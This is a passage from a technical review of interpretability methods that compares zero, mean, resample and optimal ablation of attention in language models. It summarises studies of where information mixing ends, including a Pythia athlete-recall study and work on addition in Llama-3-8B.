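If a component's average output is close to zero, mean ablation and zero ablation have almost the same effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two by ablating the 1% of individual units most involved in grammatical agreement. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations often differed significantly from zero. The study ablated single units rather than whole attention outputs, but the pattern is what we would expect from splitting an output into its average and deviation.

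Replacing the outputs of attention heads with zeros or with averages had similar effects in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, and performance on a separate arithmetic test fell by 60.2 and 55.4. These differences between zeros and averages are smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data.

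But five heads are a small part of a model, and the cut-off test replaces every head in perhaps thirty layers, so small constants could add up. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) ablated everything outside a chosen part of a model and found that zeros were too aggressive. With zeros, the experimenters had to leave more components intact to keep performance high than they did with averages.

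Zeros still have two advantages. First, they don't require a reference distribution. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeros because it measured performance on whole benchmarks, where prompts share no template and a well-matched reference distribution is hard to build. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output, including the constant part. Second, a zero contains no information about the task. An average can contain some, so passing the test with averages is slightly weaker evidence than passing it with zeros.

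### Which inputs should the average cover?

Suppose a late head writes 1 to the last token of an arithmetic prompt if the operation is addition, and 0 otherwise. Over a reference distribution of addition prompts, its average output is 1, so mean ablation preserves the information that the operation is addition. The model may pass the test even though this information arrived after the cut-off. If half the reference prompts were subtraction problems, the average would be 0.5, and over ordinary text it would be almost 0.

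A pass therefore shows that the position had received the information needed to distinguish the reference prompts. Information the prompts share may still have come from the averages. To test whether "Brett" has received "George", a reference distribution of many athletes in the same template is a good choice, since it removes the names and keeps the rest of the prompt. To test whether a position has also received information about the type of task, the experimenter should include other tasks in the reference distribution or use zeros.

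A mean over all text removes the most task information, but it can be unusual for the task being studied. For example, a head that always writes a large vector inside short factual statements may write almost nothing elsewhere. Replacing its output with its mean over web pages could then disturb later layers in the same way as replacing it with zero.

If the reference distribution contains only the test prompt, the mean equals the original output, so the model is certain to pass and the ablation is meaningless. A milder form of this problem occurs when all the reference athletes play baseball. The mean can then push every answer towards baseball, which would look like perfect recall on a test set of baseball players. Using equal numbers of athletes from each sport prevents this particular error.

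A small sample causes another problem. The average of $n$ independent prompts is

$$\hat{c} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(x_i),$$

and the last term has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single deviation. With four prompts it is half as large as a real deviation, and with 1,000 prompts about 3%. What remains of the deviations can favour particular answers.

Researchers found signs of this when they re-tested a well-known mechanism in GPT-2 small. The mechanism performs indirect object identification, which means continuing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The original study reported that the mechanism accounted for 87% of the model's preference for the right name. In the re-test, this figure rose as the averages covered more prompts, reaching 87% with about four prompts. The researchers suspect that averages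 over very few prompts push the model towards specific wrong names.

For the same task, experimenters often average over prompts in which random names replace the original ones. These averages remove information about which names appear, but preserve the fact that the answer should be a name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros in its main experiments, then checked them by replacing each component's output with a similar average over altered versions of the task's inputs, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value for a model.

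### One average for each position or each token?

Li and Janson compute a separate average for each position, using 20,000 samples. They leave the output at the first position unchanged because it does not depend on the prompt. Per-position averages suit a fixed template but are much less useful in ordinary text.

A more specific option is to average by token identity, so that "Brett" gets the average attention output over every occurrence of "Brett". The sufficiency argument still works, with one extra input. If $c^{\ell}(w_t)$ is the average for the token $w_t$ at position $t$, the final vector is

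$$\hat{x}_t^{L} = F_{k,t}\big(x_t^{k}, w_t\big).$$

The identity of the token at $t$ was available at $t$ from the start, so this kind of average brings in no information about the particular prompt from other positions. It also restores some of the same-position attention that a coarser average would remove.

But a mean computed separately for each token can contain information about which other tokens usually come before it. If nearly every "Brett" in the reference text follows "George", the average attention output at "Brett" will contain most of what attention normally copies from "George". The model could then pass the test on "George Brett" without having moved any information from "George" to "Brett" before the cut-off. This would be especially likely for rare surnames with one famous bearer.

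In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used token-based averages differently. For each head, they measured the average attention from one token type to another and the average vector that each type supplies. For a new text, they combined these averages for the tokens present. In "George Brett", the replacement at "Brett" would therefore include an average contribution from "George". This replacement would be unsuitable for the cut-off test because it still moves information about which tokens came earlier, though not about their order.

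They replaced the output of every head in three Pythia models with averages by token type, for the 1,000 most common token types, at 19 stages of training. During about the first 100 training steps, the replacement barely changed the loss. Its effect began to rise sharply around step 128 and continued to grow for the rest of training. A fully trained model depends heavily on details of the context that these averages leave out.

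### When the average matches no real activation

Suppose a late head in the two-bit model writes $u = 1$ on half the prompts and $u = -1$ on the other half, for a reason unrelated to the task. An MLP adds the following to the answer:

$$\mathrm{relu}(u+1) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(u) + \mathrm{relu}(u-1)$$

This expression is 0 when $u$ is 1 or −1, so it never affects the intact model. But the average of $u$ is 0, where the expression equals 1. Under mean ablation, every output rises by 1, the readout is always 1, and accuracy falls to 50%. The average lies between two clusters of real values, in a region where the MLP received no inputs during training.

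In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) looked for such cases in real models by plotting the values of individual attention neurons, which are the entries of a head's weighted average before it is multiplied by $W_O$. Most neurons' values had a single peak near zero, but a minority did not, and one neuron in the language model RoBERTa had two peaks, neither at zero. They proposed replacing each neuron's value with its most common value, which they call peak ablation.

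They then ablated a random half of the attention neurons in several models and measured how often the top prediction was correct.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

The most common value did better than the mean by only about two percentage points. In an image model, the results for the most common value, the mean and zero did not clearly differ. Choosing each neuron's most common value separately may also produce a combination of values that never occurs in a real activation.

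Adler and colleagues measured a related problem with averages by comparing an MLP layer's average output over many occurrences of a token with its output for the average input. In GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3, treating the two as equal lowered the similarity between predicted and actual vectors by only about 0.02 to 0.03 per layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The error was larger in two Llama models. Small errors like these can accumulate when an experimenter replaces attention in many layers.

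### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a layer's output with one that the layer produced on another prompt, so it avoids averages that match no real activation. In the model with two clusters, it sets $u$ to 1 or −1 and accuracy stays at 100%.

However, a resampled output also contains information about the wrong prompt. In the model from the previous section, where attention layers 0 and 1 each add $a/2$, mean ablation from layer 1 onward gives 100% accuracy. Resampling instead adds $a'/2$, where $a'$ is the value of $a$ in another prompt. The answer is correct when $a'$ equals $a$, but otherwise the sum is 0.5 and the model can only guess. Accuracy is 75%, even though layer 0 had already brought enough information to determine the answer.

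When researchers replaced all the activations in a Pythia model with their averages on the athlete task, accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three sports. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement values pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport.

Resampling may have reduced performance so much in Pochinkov and colleagues' results for the same reason. Their replacements also came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which resemble the test inputs much less than another prompt from the same template would.

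In the cut-off test, the experimenter must also decide whether all later layers should use the same replacement prompt. If they do, the resampled outputs are consistent with one another and can together push the model toward the wrong athlete. If each layer uses a different prompt, the replacements may conflict in ways that never occur in the intact model.

Resampling is better for testing whether later attention still carries information that affects the answer, which is why Chan and colleagues prefer it. But it is too strict for testing whether a position already has enough information.

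### Optimal ablation

If any constant is acceptable, the experimenter can search for the one that does the least damage. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. For a component $\mathcal{A}$ of a model $M$, they choose

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L\big(M_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is the model's output when $a$ replaces the component's output, and $L$ measures how far this is from the intact model's output.

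The harm from ablation can be separated into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into a state they never reached in training. All total ablations delete the same information, so any difference between them comes from spoofing.

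No total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant $a^{*}$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the replacement is $a$, so that $a^{*}$ minimizes $g$. If a method draws a random replacement $A$ independently of the prompt, its expected loss is the average of $g(A)$, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $g(a^{*})$. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which $A$ is constant.

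The three versions of the two-bit model illustrate this, with ablation starting after the second token has enough information to answer.

| Late attention in the intact model | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 1 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adds the second half of $a$ | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Writes 1 or −1, unrelated to the task | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

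Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, ablating one attention head or MLP layer at a time. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with mean ablation. Mean ablation did much less damage than zero ablation, but about two-thirds of its damage came from spoofing.

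The gap remained large when they ablated many connections at once. They searched for the best set of 1,000 connections to keep and ablated the rest. With optimal constants, the loss was 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampling.

They also applied optimal ablation to the cut-off test itself and called the result the Optimal Constant Attention lens. It replaces the attention outputs at the last token with trained constants in every layer after a chosen one, and leaves the MLP layers running. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the loss relative to the intact model's predictions fell below 0.01 when ablation began after about layer 35. The tuned lens, a linear map trained to predict the final vector from an earlier one, did not reach a loss that low at any layer.

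Optimal constants take more work because there is no formula for them. Li and Janson start from the task average and improve it by gradient descent. For a cut-off at layer 2 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, this means training 30 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or 76,800 numbers, for a single position, compared with about 6.6 million for a tuned lens. The constants are the same for every prompt, so they cannot store a separate answer for each athlete, but they may still suit the training prompts better than new ones. The experimenter should therefore measure accuracy on athletes left out of the training.

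If a model passes with trained constants, the position must still hold the prompt-specific information, but the MLP layers may be able to use it only with constants that the intact model never produces. This is less of a concern with simple averages because they aren't chosen to improve the answers. If a model fails with averages but passes with optimal constants on new prompts, the information had already arrived and the averages caused the failure.

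## What did the test find when a model recalled athletes' sports?

In *Fact Finding* (2023), the athlete study mentioned in earlier sections, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model looks up a fact. They mean-ablated later attention to simplify the problem. If the early layers had already brought the parts of a name together, the lookup would reduce to a stack of MLP layers working at a single position. This was largely true, as accuracy fell only slightly when they ablated all attention from layer 2 onward.

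### The prompts and the athletes

Google DeepMind chose the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia because it was the smallest model that could recall the sports of many athletes. Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished line such as "Fact: George Brett plays the sport of". The example made the model much better at the task. Without it, the model often predicted "his" or "her" as the next word. The team guesses that the example raises the model's scores for all sports and has little effect on how it looks up the athlete. The example used golf to avoid favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the test.

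The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The intact model therefore scores 100%.

Lucky guesses can pass this filter. If the model had not memorised the sports of 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, it would be right about 333 times, and those answers would look like memorised facts. The 50% threshold reduces this problem, since the model's confidence will rarely be that high when it guesses. But the threshold may not exclude guesses based on a hint, such as a surname that many baseball players share. Such a guess doesn't depend on the first name, so the model would probably still make it after the ablation, which would make the result look slightly better than it should.

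### Building a readout from one attention head

The team first looked for the components that write the answer at the last token, "of". They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output for an athlete in a different sport, but only in the input to the unembedding, which isolates the component's direct effect. The few components that mattered much included several heads that mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name. These heads raised the score of the correct sport without any further processing, so the vector at the name must already have contained the sport.

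The most important head was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16). At "of", it reads the sport from "Brett" and raises the score of "baseball". At "Brett", it usually attends to its own position and writes a signal there that the next five most important heads read in later layers.

The team turned this head into a classifier. For each sport $s$, with unembedding vector $u_s$, the score is

$$\text{score}_s = u_s^{\top} W_O W_V \left(x^{16} - \bar{x}^{16}\right),$$

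where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's own matrices, $x^{16}$ is the residual stream at the last name token on entry to layer 16, and $\bar{x}^{16}$ is its average. The sport with the highest score is the answer. This classifier was right for 98% of the athletes, although nobody had trained it on labelled examples. The missing 2% is at least partly due to the choice of position. The model may recognise some athletes before their name is complete, for instance after four tokens out of five, and L16H20 sometimes reads from the earlier token. The classifier always uses the last one.

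For much of the project, the team used an ordinary trained probe, which also did well by layer 6. They came to prefer the classifier built from the model's weights, partly because it leaves all the labelled athletes available for testing.

### Reading the sport before layer 16

To find out when the sport becomes readable, the team applied the same classifier to earlier layers, each time subtracting the average for that layer. This is itself a form of mean ablation. The residual stream at layer 16 is the stream at an earlier layer $\ell$ plus everything the layers in between have added:

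$$x^{16} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{j=\ell}^{15}\left(a^{j} + m^{j}\right)$$

Replacing every output in the sum with its average gives $\hat{x}^{16} = x^{\ell} + (\bar{x}^{16} - \bar{x}^{\ell})$. The classifier then subtracts $\bar{x}^{16}$, which leaves

$$\hat{x}^{16} - \bar{x}^{16} = x^{\ell} - \bar{x}^{\ell}.$$

Centring the vector at layer 6 and classifying it is therefore the same as mean-ablating every attention and MLP layer from there to layer 16. This ablates more than the cut-off test, which leaves the MLP layers intact.

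Accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and changed little after about layer 8. Yet MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had large effects on the signal that head L16H20 read. The team attributes these effects to the layers amplifying a sport signal that earlier layers had produced.

The vector at "Brett" could still have depended on the golf example, so the team also ran the model on names alone, with only a start-of-text marker in front. They included the marker because models often give the first token of a text an extremely large vector, which would have distorted "George". Accuracy fell a little, but the classifier could still identify most athletes' sports. The model seems to look up an athlete's sport when it encounters the name, whether or not the text has mentioned sport.

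### Ablating attention from layer 2 onward

The team then mean-ablated the attention outputs from layer 2 onward, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Ablating attention layer 0 or 1 instead had what they call a "catastrophic" effect. The lookup therefore depended on the first two attention layers and only slightly on the later ones.

The next table shows how the simplifications add up. In the last two rows, the prompt contains only the start marker and the name.

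| Version of the model | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, nothing ablated before the readout | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, attention ablated from layer 2 | 85% | 94% |
| Name only, MLP layer 1 also ablated | 81% | 90% |

Removing both the rest of the prompt and all later attention lowered accuracy by four or five percentage points. At layer 15, the drop was four points, or about 60 of the 1,500 athletes. The possible causes cannot be separated using the combined figures. Some lookups may use the golf example, some long names may need more than two layers of mixing, and replacing attention outputs with constants may disrupt some MLP layers.

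For two-token names, Google DeepMind trained a linear probe on the sum of what the two tokens supply before MLP layer 2. Its accuracy was about 50%, and chance is 33%. The classifier and the set of names differ from those in the table, but the gap between 50% and 85% is too large to dismiss. Most of the knowledge about individual athletes becomes readable only after the MLP layers have processed the combined name.

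The lookup has no clear endpoint. With attention ablated, accuracy still rose from 85% after layer 6 to 94% after layer 15, and only MLP layers could have caused the increase. The Google DeepMind team ended its simplified model at layer 6 because the gains shrank after about layer 5, but says it could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. The team believes the later MLP layers only strengthen the signal, which could raise accuracy if the correct sport was present at layer 6 but too weak for the classifier to pick out. The later layers might also look up a few athletes' sports.

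### What the first two layers assemble

The team also ablated MLP layer 1, which lowered performance by four more points but let them describe the first two layers almost exactly. MLP layer 0 in Pythia works as a second embedding table, so when MLP layer 1 outputs a constant, the first two layers only use attention to move embeddings between positions.

For names with two tokens, the team also froze the attention patterns at their average values. The vector at the surname on entry to layer 2 then becomes a sum:

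$$x^{2} \approx b + \big[E(w_2) + M_0(w_2)\big] + \big[H_0 E(w_1) + H_1\big(E(w_1) + M_0(w_1)\big)\big]$$

Here $w_1$ is the first name, $w_2$ the surname, $E$ the embedding, $M_0$ the output of MLP layer 0, and $b$ a constant that comes from the start marker. $H_0$ and $H_1$ are the linear maps that the frozen heads in layers 0 and 1 apply to the first name. Ablating MLP layer 1 had already reduced accuracy, and freezing the patterns reduced it only a little further.

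The formula has one term for each name and no term for their combination. For "Tim Duncan", it adds a vector for "Tim" as a first name to a vector for "Duncan" as a surname. The heads write first names into a different subspace from surnames, so "Duncan" as a first name would produce a different vector. Adding separate vectors cannot solve the problem of Al Gray and Bo Stone, so the MLP layers that follow have to respond to the combination. The team did not work out a similar sum for athletes with longer names.

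According to Google DeepMind, MLP layer 1 also seems to help the later heads distinguish athletes' names from other names, and so determine whether to extract a sport. It affects the keys that those heads match against rather than the values they copy. These accuracy figures don't measure this effect because the classifier always chooses one of three sports, so it would give the same answer even if the model no longer recognised George Brett as an athlete.

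### How much the result supports

On this account, the model recalls an athlete's sport in three stages. Attention layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the name at its last position, MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the result into a vector from which the sport is linearly readable, and attention heads in later layers move the sport to the end of the prompt.

Attention heads beyond layer 2 don't matter for looking up the sport at the athlete's name, but later heads still have to move the sport to the "of" token. The post's heading for the ablation result, "Attention heads don't matter beyond layer 2", is therefore true only of the lookup.

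Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models extract facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues also cite the paper's finding that the heads which extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt asks about something else. Later attention therefore moves facts the model has already looked up, including some the prompt does not need.

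Google DeepMind also limits its claim about the order of the first two stages. Gathering the tokens and looking up the sport can't be completely separate, since a surname alone often hints at the sport. The team claims only that much of the accuracy beyond what a guess from the last token would achieve comes after the model has combined the name's tokens. The figures support this weaker claim well, but they don't show that the model has finished combining the tokens of every athlete's name by layer 2, or that the later attention layers move nothing relevant in the intact model.

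Nanda and colleagues expect models to recall other facts about named people and things in a similar way, and think earlier research broadly supports this. They are less confident about multi-step questions, such as finding the birthplace of a team's coach.

### Trying to reverse-engineer the lookup

The ablations left Google DeepMind's team with a much smaller network to study. For two-token names, five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each took the sum of the two tokens' vectors and chose between three sports. This network was right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. The team tested two ideas about how it worked.

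The simpler idea was that individual neurons recognise names in a single step. One neuron might respond to both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" and directly write facts about both. It would also respond incorrectly to "Michael Duncan", but if each athlete activated a different set of neurons, the errors would tend to cancel. On this account, the five layers could work in parallel because no neuron would depend on another's output. The same neurons would also supply every fact about a given person.

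Both predictions failed. Mean-ablating the connections between pairs of MLP layers clearly reduced performance, especially for connections from layer 2. The team also collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and ablated one neuron at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only pair of facts with even a moderate correlation was the year he entered the professional draft and the year he played in the Olympics.

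A third experiment measured where the model computes the AND. For a neuron with average activation $\mathbb{E}$, and with $A$ for "the first name is Michael" and $B$ for "the surname is Jordan", the team defined the non-linear excess as

$$\mathbb{E}(A, B) - \mathbb{E}(\text{not }A, B) - \mathbb{E}(A, \text{not }B) + \mathbb{E}(\text{not }A, \text{not }B).$$

A neuron that adds up separate signals for the two names scores 0, a perfect AND scores 1, and an OR scores −1. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the total excess over simple addition that reached head L16H20 arose inside the neurons that write directly to it. Much of the combination must have happened in earlier neurons, whose output these neurons then used. The team cautions that the measurement involved many subjective choices, although the result held up when they varied them.

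The other idea was that the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, like a hash function, and later layers use the code to look up facts. Scrambling would make "Michael Jordan" dissimilar to "Michael Smith", which is useful because a shared first name is weak evidence of a shared sport. The strict form of this idea also failed. A scrambling stage should not contain knowledge about sport, but a trained probe identified the sport with steadily increasing accuracy from the first of these layers on. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1.

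A weaker version of the claim may still be right. If a layer processed first and last names separately, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same sum as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". On a scale where 0 means the sums are equal and 1 means the swapped names come no closer than random ones, most of the trained layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. After the team shuffled their weights, the layers scored 0.2 to 0.4. The trained layers seem to separate names that share a token, but they also start to identify the sport as they do.

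The team found one neuron with a recognisable role. This neuron, in layer 5, responded more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. Mean-ablating it raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while zeroing it raised the loss to 0.559. Most of the damage from zeroing it therefore came from removing its average activity, rather than from losing information about each athlete. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

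Nanda and colleagues stopped after six or seven person-months of full-time work and say they have "essentially given up" on a complete explanation. They now doubt that one exists in a form people could understand. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict George Brett's sport, so training has little structure to exploit and does not favour a neat arrangement of the facts. Small networks that they trained to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers were no easier to interpret. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table for whole names and studying how later layers use the results. They acknowledge that 1,500 facts were few for a network with about 50,000 neurons.

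Building such a lookup table from scratch may be easier than decoding one that training has produced. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes how to construct an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts. The capacity of these MLPs scales with parameter count much as it does in trained ones. A transformer can use them for recall, and swapping the whole MLP block changes the facts it recalls. This shows that a transformer can work with a lookup table that people understand how to build, but not that Pythia's layers use the same design.

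In a later review, Nanda called the project's results "fairly negative" and said the project had taken much longer than it should have. He was more positive about the ablations and the classifier. He described the circuit analysis as among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted he was biased, and said he had seen little research that built on it.

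## Where does mixing end in other models and tasks?

In the athlete study, the last token of a name needed to read other tokens only in the first two of 32 layers. Most other studies look at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and find that mixing ends much later. It ends about halfway through the network when the model solves addition problems, and continues almost to the last layer when it copies a name. Few of these studies used mean ablation. The rest zeroed, skipped or masked attention, or changed the vectors that attention reads, so their end points do not all mean the same thing.

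### Freezing, noise and skipping

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), Amit Ben-Artzy and Roy Schwartz looked for where mixing ends in four language models with six or seven billion parameters. They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, on naming capital cities, answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles. They tested Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, on sums such as "1+2+3=" with single-digit answers.

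Their first two interventions change the vectors at every earlier token and leave the current token's vector alone. One replaces those vectors after a chosen layer with noise of the same length. The other freezes them, so all later layers read them as they stood after that layer. On the capitals task, all three models did about as well as usual when the experimenters froze the vectors for the top half of the layers or inserted noise in the top 30%. As the intervention started at later layers, accuracy in almost every case stayed near chance up to a critical layer and then jumped. The critical layer ranged from 8 (freezing Llama2-7B) to 25 (shuffling the entries of Yi-6B's vectors).

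A third intervention replaces the vectors at "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the vectors were replaced below the top third of the layers, but still answered "Rome" when they were replaced in the top third.

The swap is good evidence that the last token no longer needs the country's vector. Freezing shows less, because the last token can still read the frozen vectors in every later layer. If a model still performs well after freezing, the useful processing at its earlier tokens is finished, but the last token may not have finished reading them.

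On arithmetic, freezing Llemma's earlier tokens from layer 16 onward had almost no effect, while noise was harmless only in the top 10% of layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested zero ablation by skipping attention entirely from a chosen layer onward, and accuracy on sums fell to chance in every case. On the other three tasks, skipping attention did about as much harm as shuffling, and Llama2-7B could still answer questions about a passage when attention stopped after 27 layers.

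Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that a model has to keep using attention when adding numbers because every token affects the answer. That would fit the freezing result, since the numbers' own vectors could be ready by layer 16 while the last token kept attending to them. But zeroing attention's output can also break later layers that rely on its constant part. A chance-level score is consistent with both explanations, though repeating the test with averages instead of zeros might separate them.

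### Addition in Llama-3-8B

Mamidanna and colleagues found that mixing ends much more sharply in Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers. Their main task was A+B+C, with each number between 0 and 100. Each number and each answer is a single token.

They began with the early layers. After the first $k$ layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over sums that have the same token $w_t$ in the same position:

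$$\tilde{x}_t^{k} = \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{k}(X') \mid X'_t = w_t\big]$$

In "12+30+45=", the vector at "30" still contains the number 30 and its place as the middle term of a sum, but nothing about 12. The vector at "=" becomes the same for every sum. The vector at "12" doesn't change, because only a start marker comes before it. This is mean ablation of the whole residual stream, using averages by token identity. It removes early mixing instead of late mixing, so it can be used to find the latest layer at which mixing can begin.

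Faithfulness stayed high when the averages covered layers 0 to 14 and collapsed when they also covered layer 15. (One sentence in the paper gives the number of averaged layers as 14, but the rest of the paper uses 15.)

To find where mixing can end, Mamidanna and colleagues switched to attention masking while keeping the averages in place. They first let every token except the last read only itself and the start marker, which did not hurt performance. They then also blocked the last token from reading the other tokens, starting from the top layer. Performance stayed high as long as the last token could read them in layers 15 and 16.

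The reduced model has 15 layers in which the tokens exchange no numbers, two in which the last token receives them, and 15 in which the last token receives nothing from the other tokens. Its faithfulness on A+B+C was 0.995. So the model can compute a sum such as 12+30+45 without first computing 12+30 at the second number.

Even within the two transfer layers, most attention heads were unnecessary. Removing 59 of the 64 heads still left accuracy at 95.5%. Three of the remaining heads each attended mainly to a different number. The experimenters also applied the unembedding to the last token's intermediate vectors, and the correct answer became readable only around layer 24. That leaves about seven layers to compute the sum after the last number arrives.

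A separate experiment also suggests that the two layers are important. In an otherwise intact model, cutting the last token's attention to other tokens in layer 15 alone hurt every task, and doing the same in layer 16 hurt all but two.

Layers 0 to 14 still contribute, however. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways to stop tokens from exchanging information in these layers, such as letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker, and faithfulness fell to zero with all of them. They think the early layers use context to identify the type of problem. The averages preserve that information because they cover only one kind of sum. If the reference distribution included other tasks, mixing would probably have to begin earlier.

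The same two layers do not work for every task.

| Prompt given to Llama-3-8B | Intact model's accuracy | Faithfulness of the reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A−B−C | 0.748 | 0.995 |
| A−B+C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| A+B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| A×B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Story about adding up cookies | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| Python program that prints a+b | 0.999 | 0.001 |

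The reduced model fails almost completely on the story and program problems, although the intact model gets nearly all of them right. In the program problems, the model has to connect each variable name to its value before it can use the value, so mixing may need to begin earlier. The last token may also need to read from earlier tokens for more layers. The scores do not show which restriction caused the failure.

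In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, two older models, the best compromise was nine averaged layers followed by seven or eight transfer layers. Transfer to the last token therefore ends after layer 15 or 16, as in Llama-3-8B, but has to start much earlier. Faithfulness on A+B was only 0.620 and 0.647, so these end points are much less certain.

### Does Yan's boundary agree?

Yan ran a zero-ablation sweep on the same model, using sums of two numbers with answers from 200 to 999. The table and text differ by one layer on where accuracy collapses, but converting the layer numbers resolves most of the discrepancy.

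The main text numbers the layers from 1 to 32, and the table's ablated ranges also end at 32, so the table's numbering appears to start at 1. In the appendix, the same ablation ends at layer 31, which implies numbering from 0. If the boundary given in the main text is also numbered from 0, all the results agree.

| Source of the boundary | Last attention layer needed, as printed | Counted from 0 |
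|---|---|---|
| Mamidanna and colleagues | 16 | 16 |
| Yan's table | 17 | 16, if the table counts from 1 |
| Yan's text | 16 | 16 if the text counts from 0, or 15 if it counts from 1 |

The appendix doesn't settle the matter, because it has a curve only for the patching experiment, not for the ablation. But the patching results support the table. Yan replaced the last token's vector with one from another sum. This never transferred the other sum's answer up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17 on. If those numbers also count from 1, the last token receives what it needs in layer 16 counted from 0, which is the last layer where Mamidanna and colleagues had to leave attention open.

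The results differ slightly on layer 15. When Yan replaced the vectors of all tokens but the last with those from another sum just after that layer (16 in Yan's numbering), the model gave the other sum's answer about 99% of the time. The last token must therefore have read nearly everything it needed in layer 16 or later. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the model needed layer 15 even for sums of two numbers. Yan's prompts use larger numbers and end with a space after the equals sign, and either difference may change when the last token reads from the others.

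The two studies also seem to disagree about the start marker. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to it was "devastating", so they let tokens attend to it in every masked layer. Yan removed all attention after the boundary, including to the marker, and the model could still add.

The different interventions could explain this. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its weight to the marker and 0.05 to its own position. If the experimenter masks every other token, including the marker, the softmax raises the weight on the head's own position to 1, so the head writes 20 times as much of its own token's information as usual. If the experimenter zeroes the head's output, the head writes nothing, which is close to what it normally writes if the marker's value vector is small, as it is for many attention sinks. Neither result means that the marker carries information about the sum, since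 the marker is the same in every prompt.

Yan's result also makes it harder to attribute Llemma's failure to zeroing alone. Both experiments zeroed attention in decoder-only models of similar size doing addition, but only Llama-3-8B tolerated this from the middle of the network onward. Llemma was also less reliable with attention intact, solving about 80% of the two-number problems and about half of those with three numbers. It may use less consistent methods, or its later layers may depend more on the constant part of attention's output.

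### An end point for one piece of information

An end point can also apply to one part of the input. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers with ten layers to find a digit of a number $N$ in base $B$. The prompt gives $N$, $B$ and the digit's position $D$, and the correct answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has two digits, both equal to 15. The models answered 99.83% of new combinations of $N$ and $B$ correctly.

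The experimenters then masked attention from the answer positions to the token that holds $D$, and left all other attention intact.

| Layers in which the answer positions could not read $D$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All (0 to 9) | 32.06% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |

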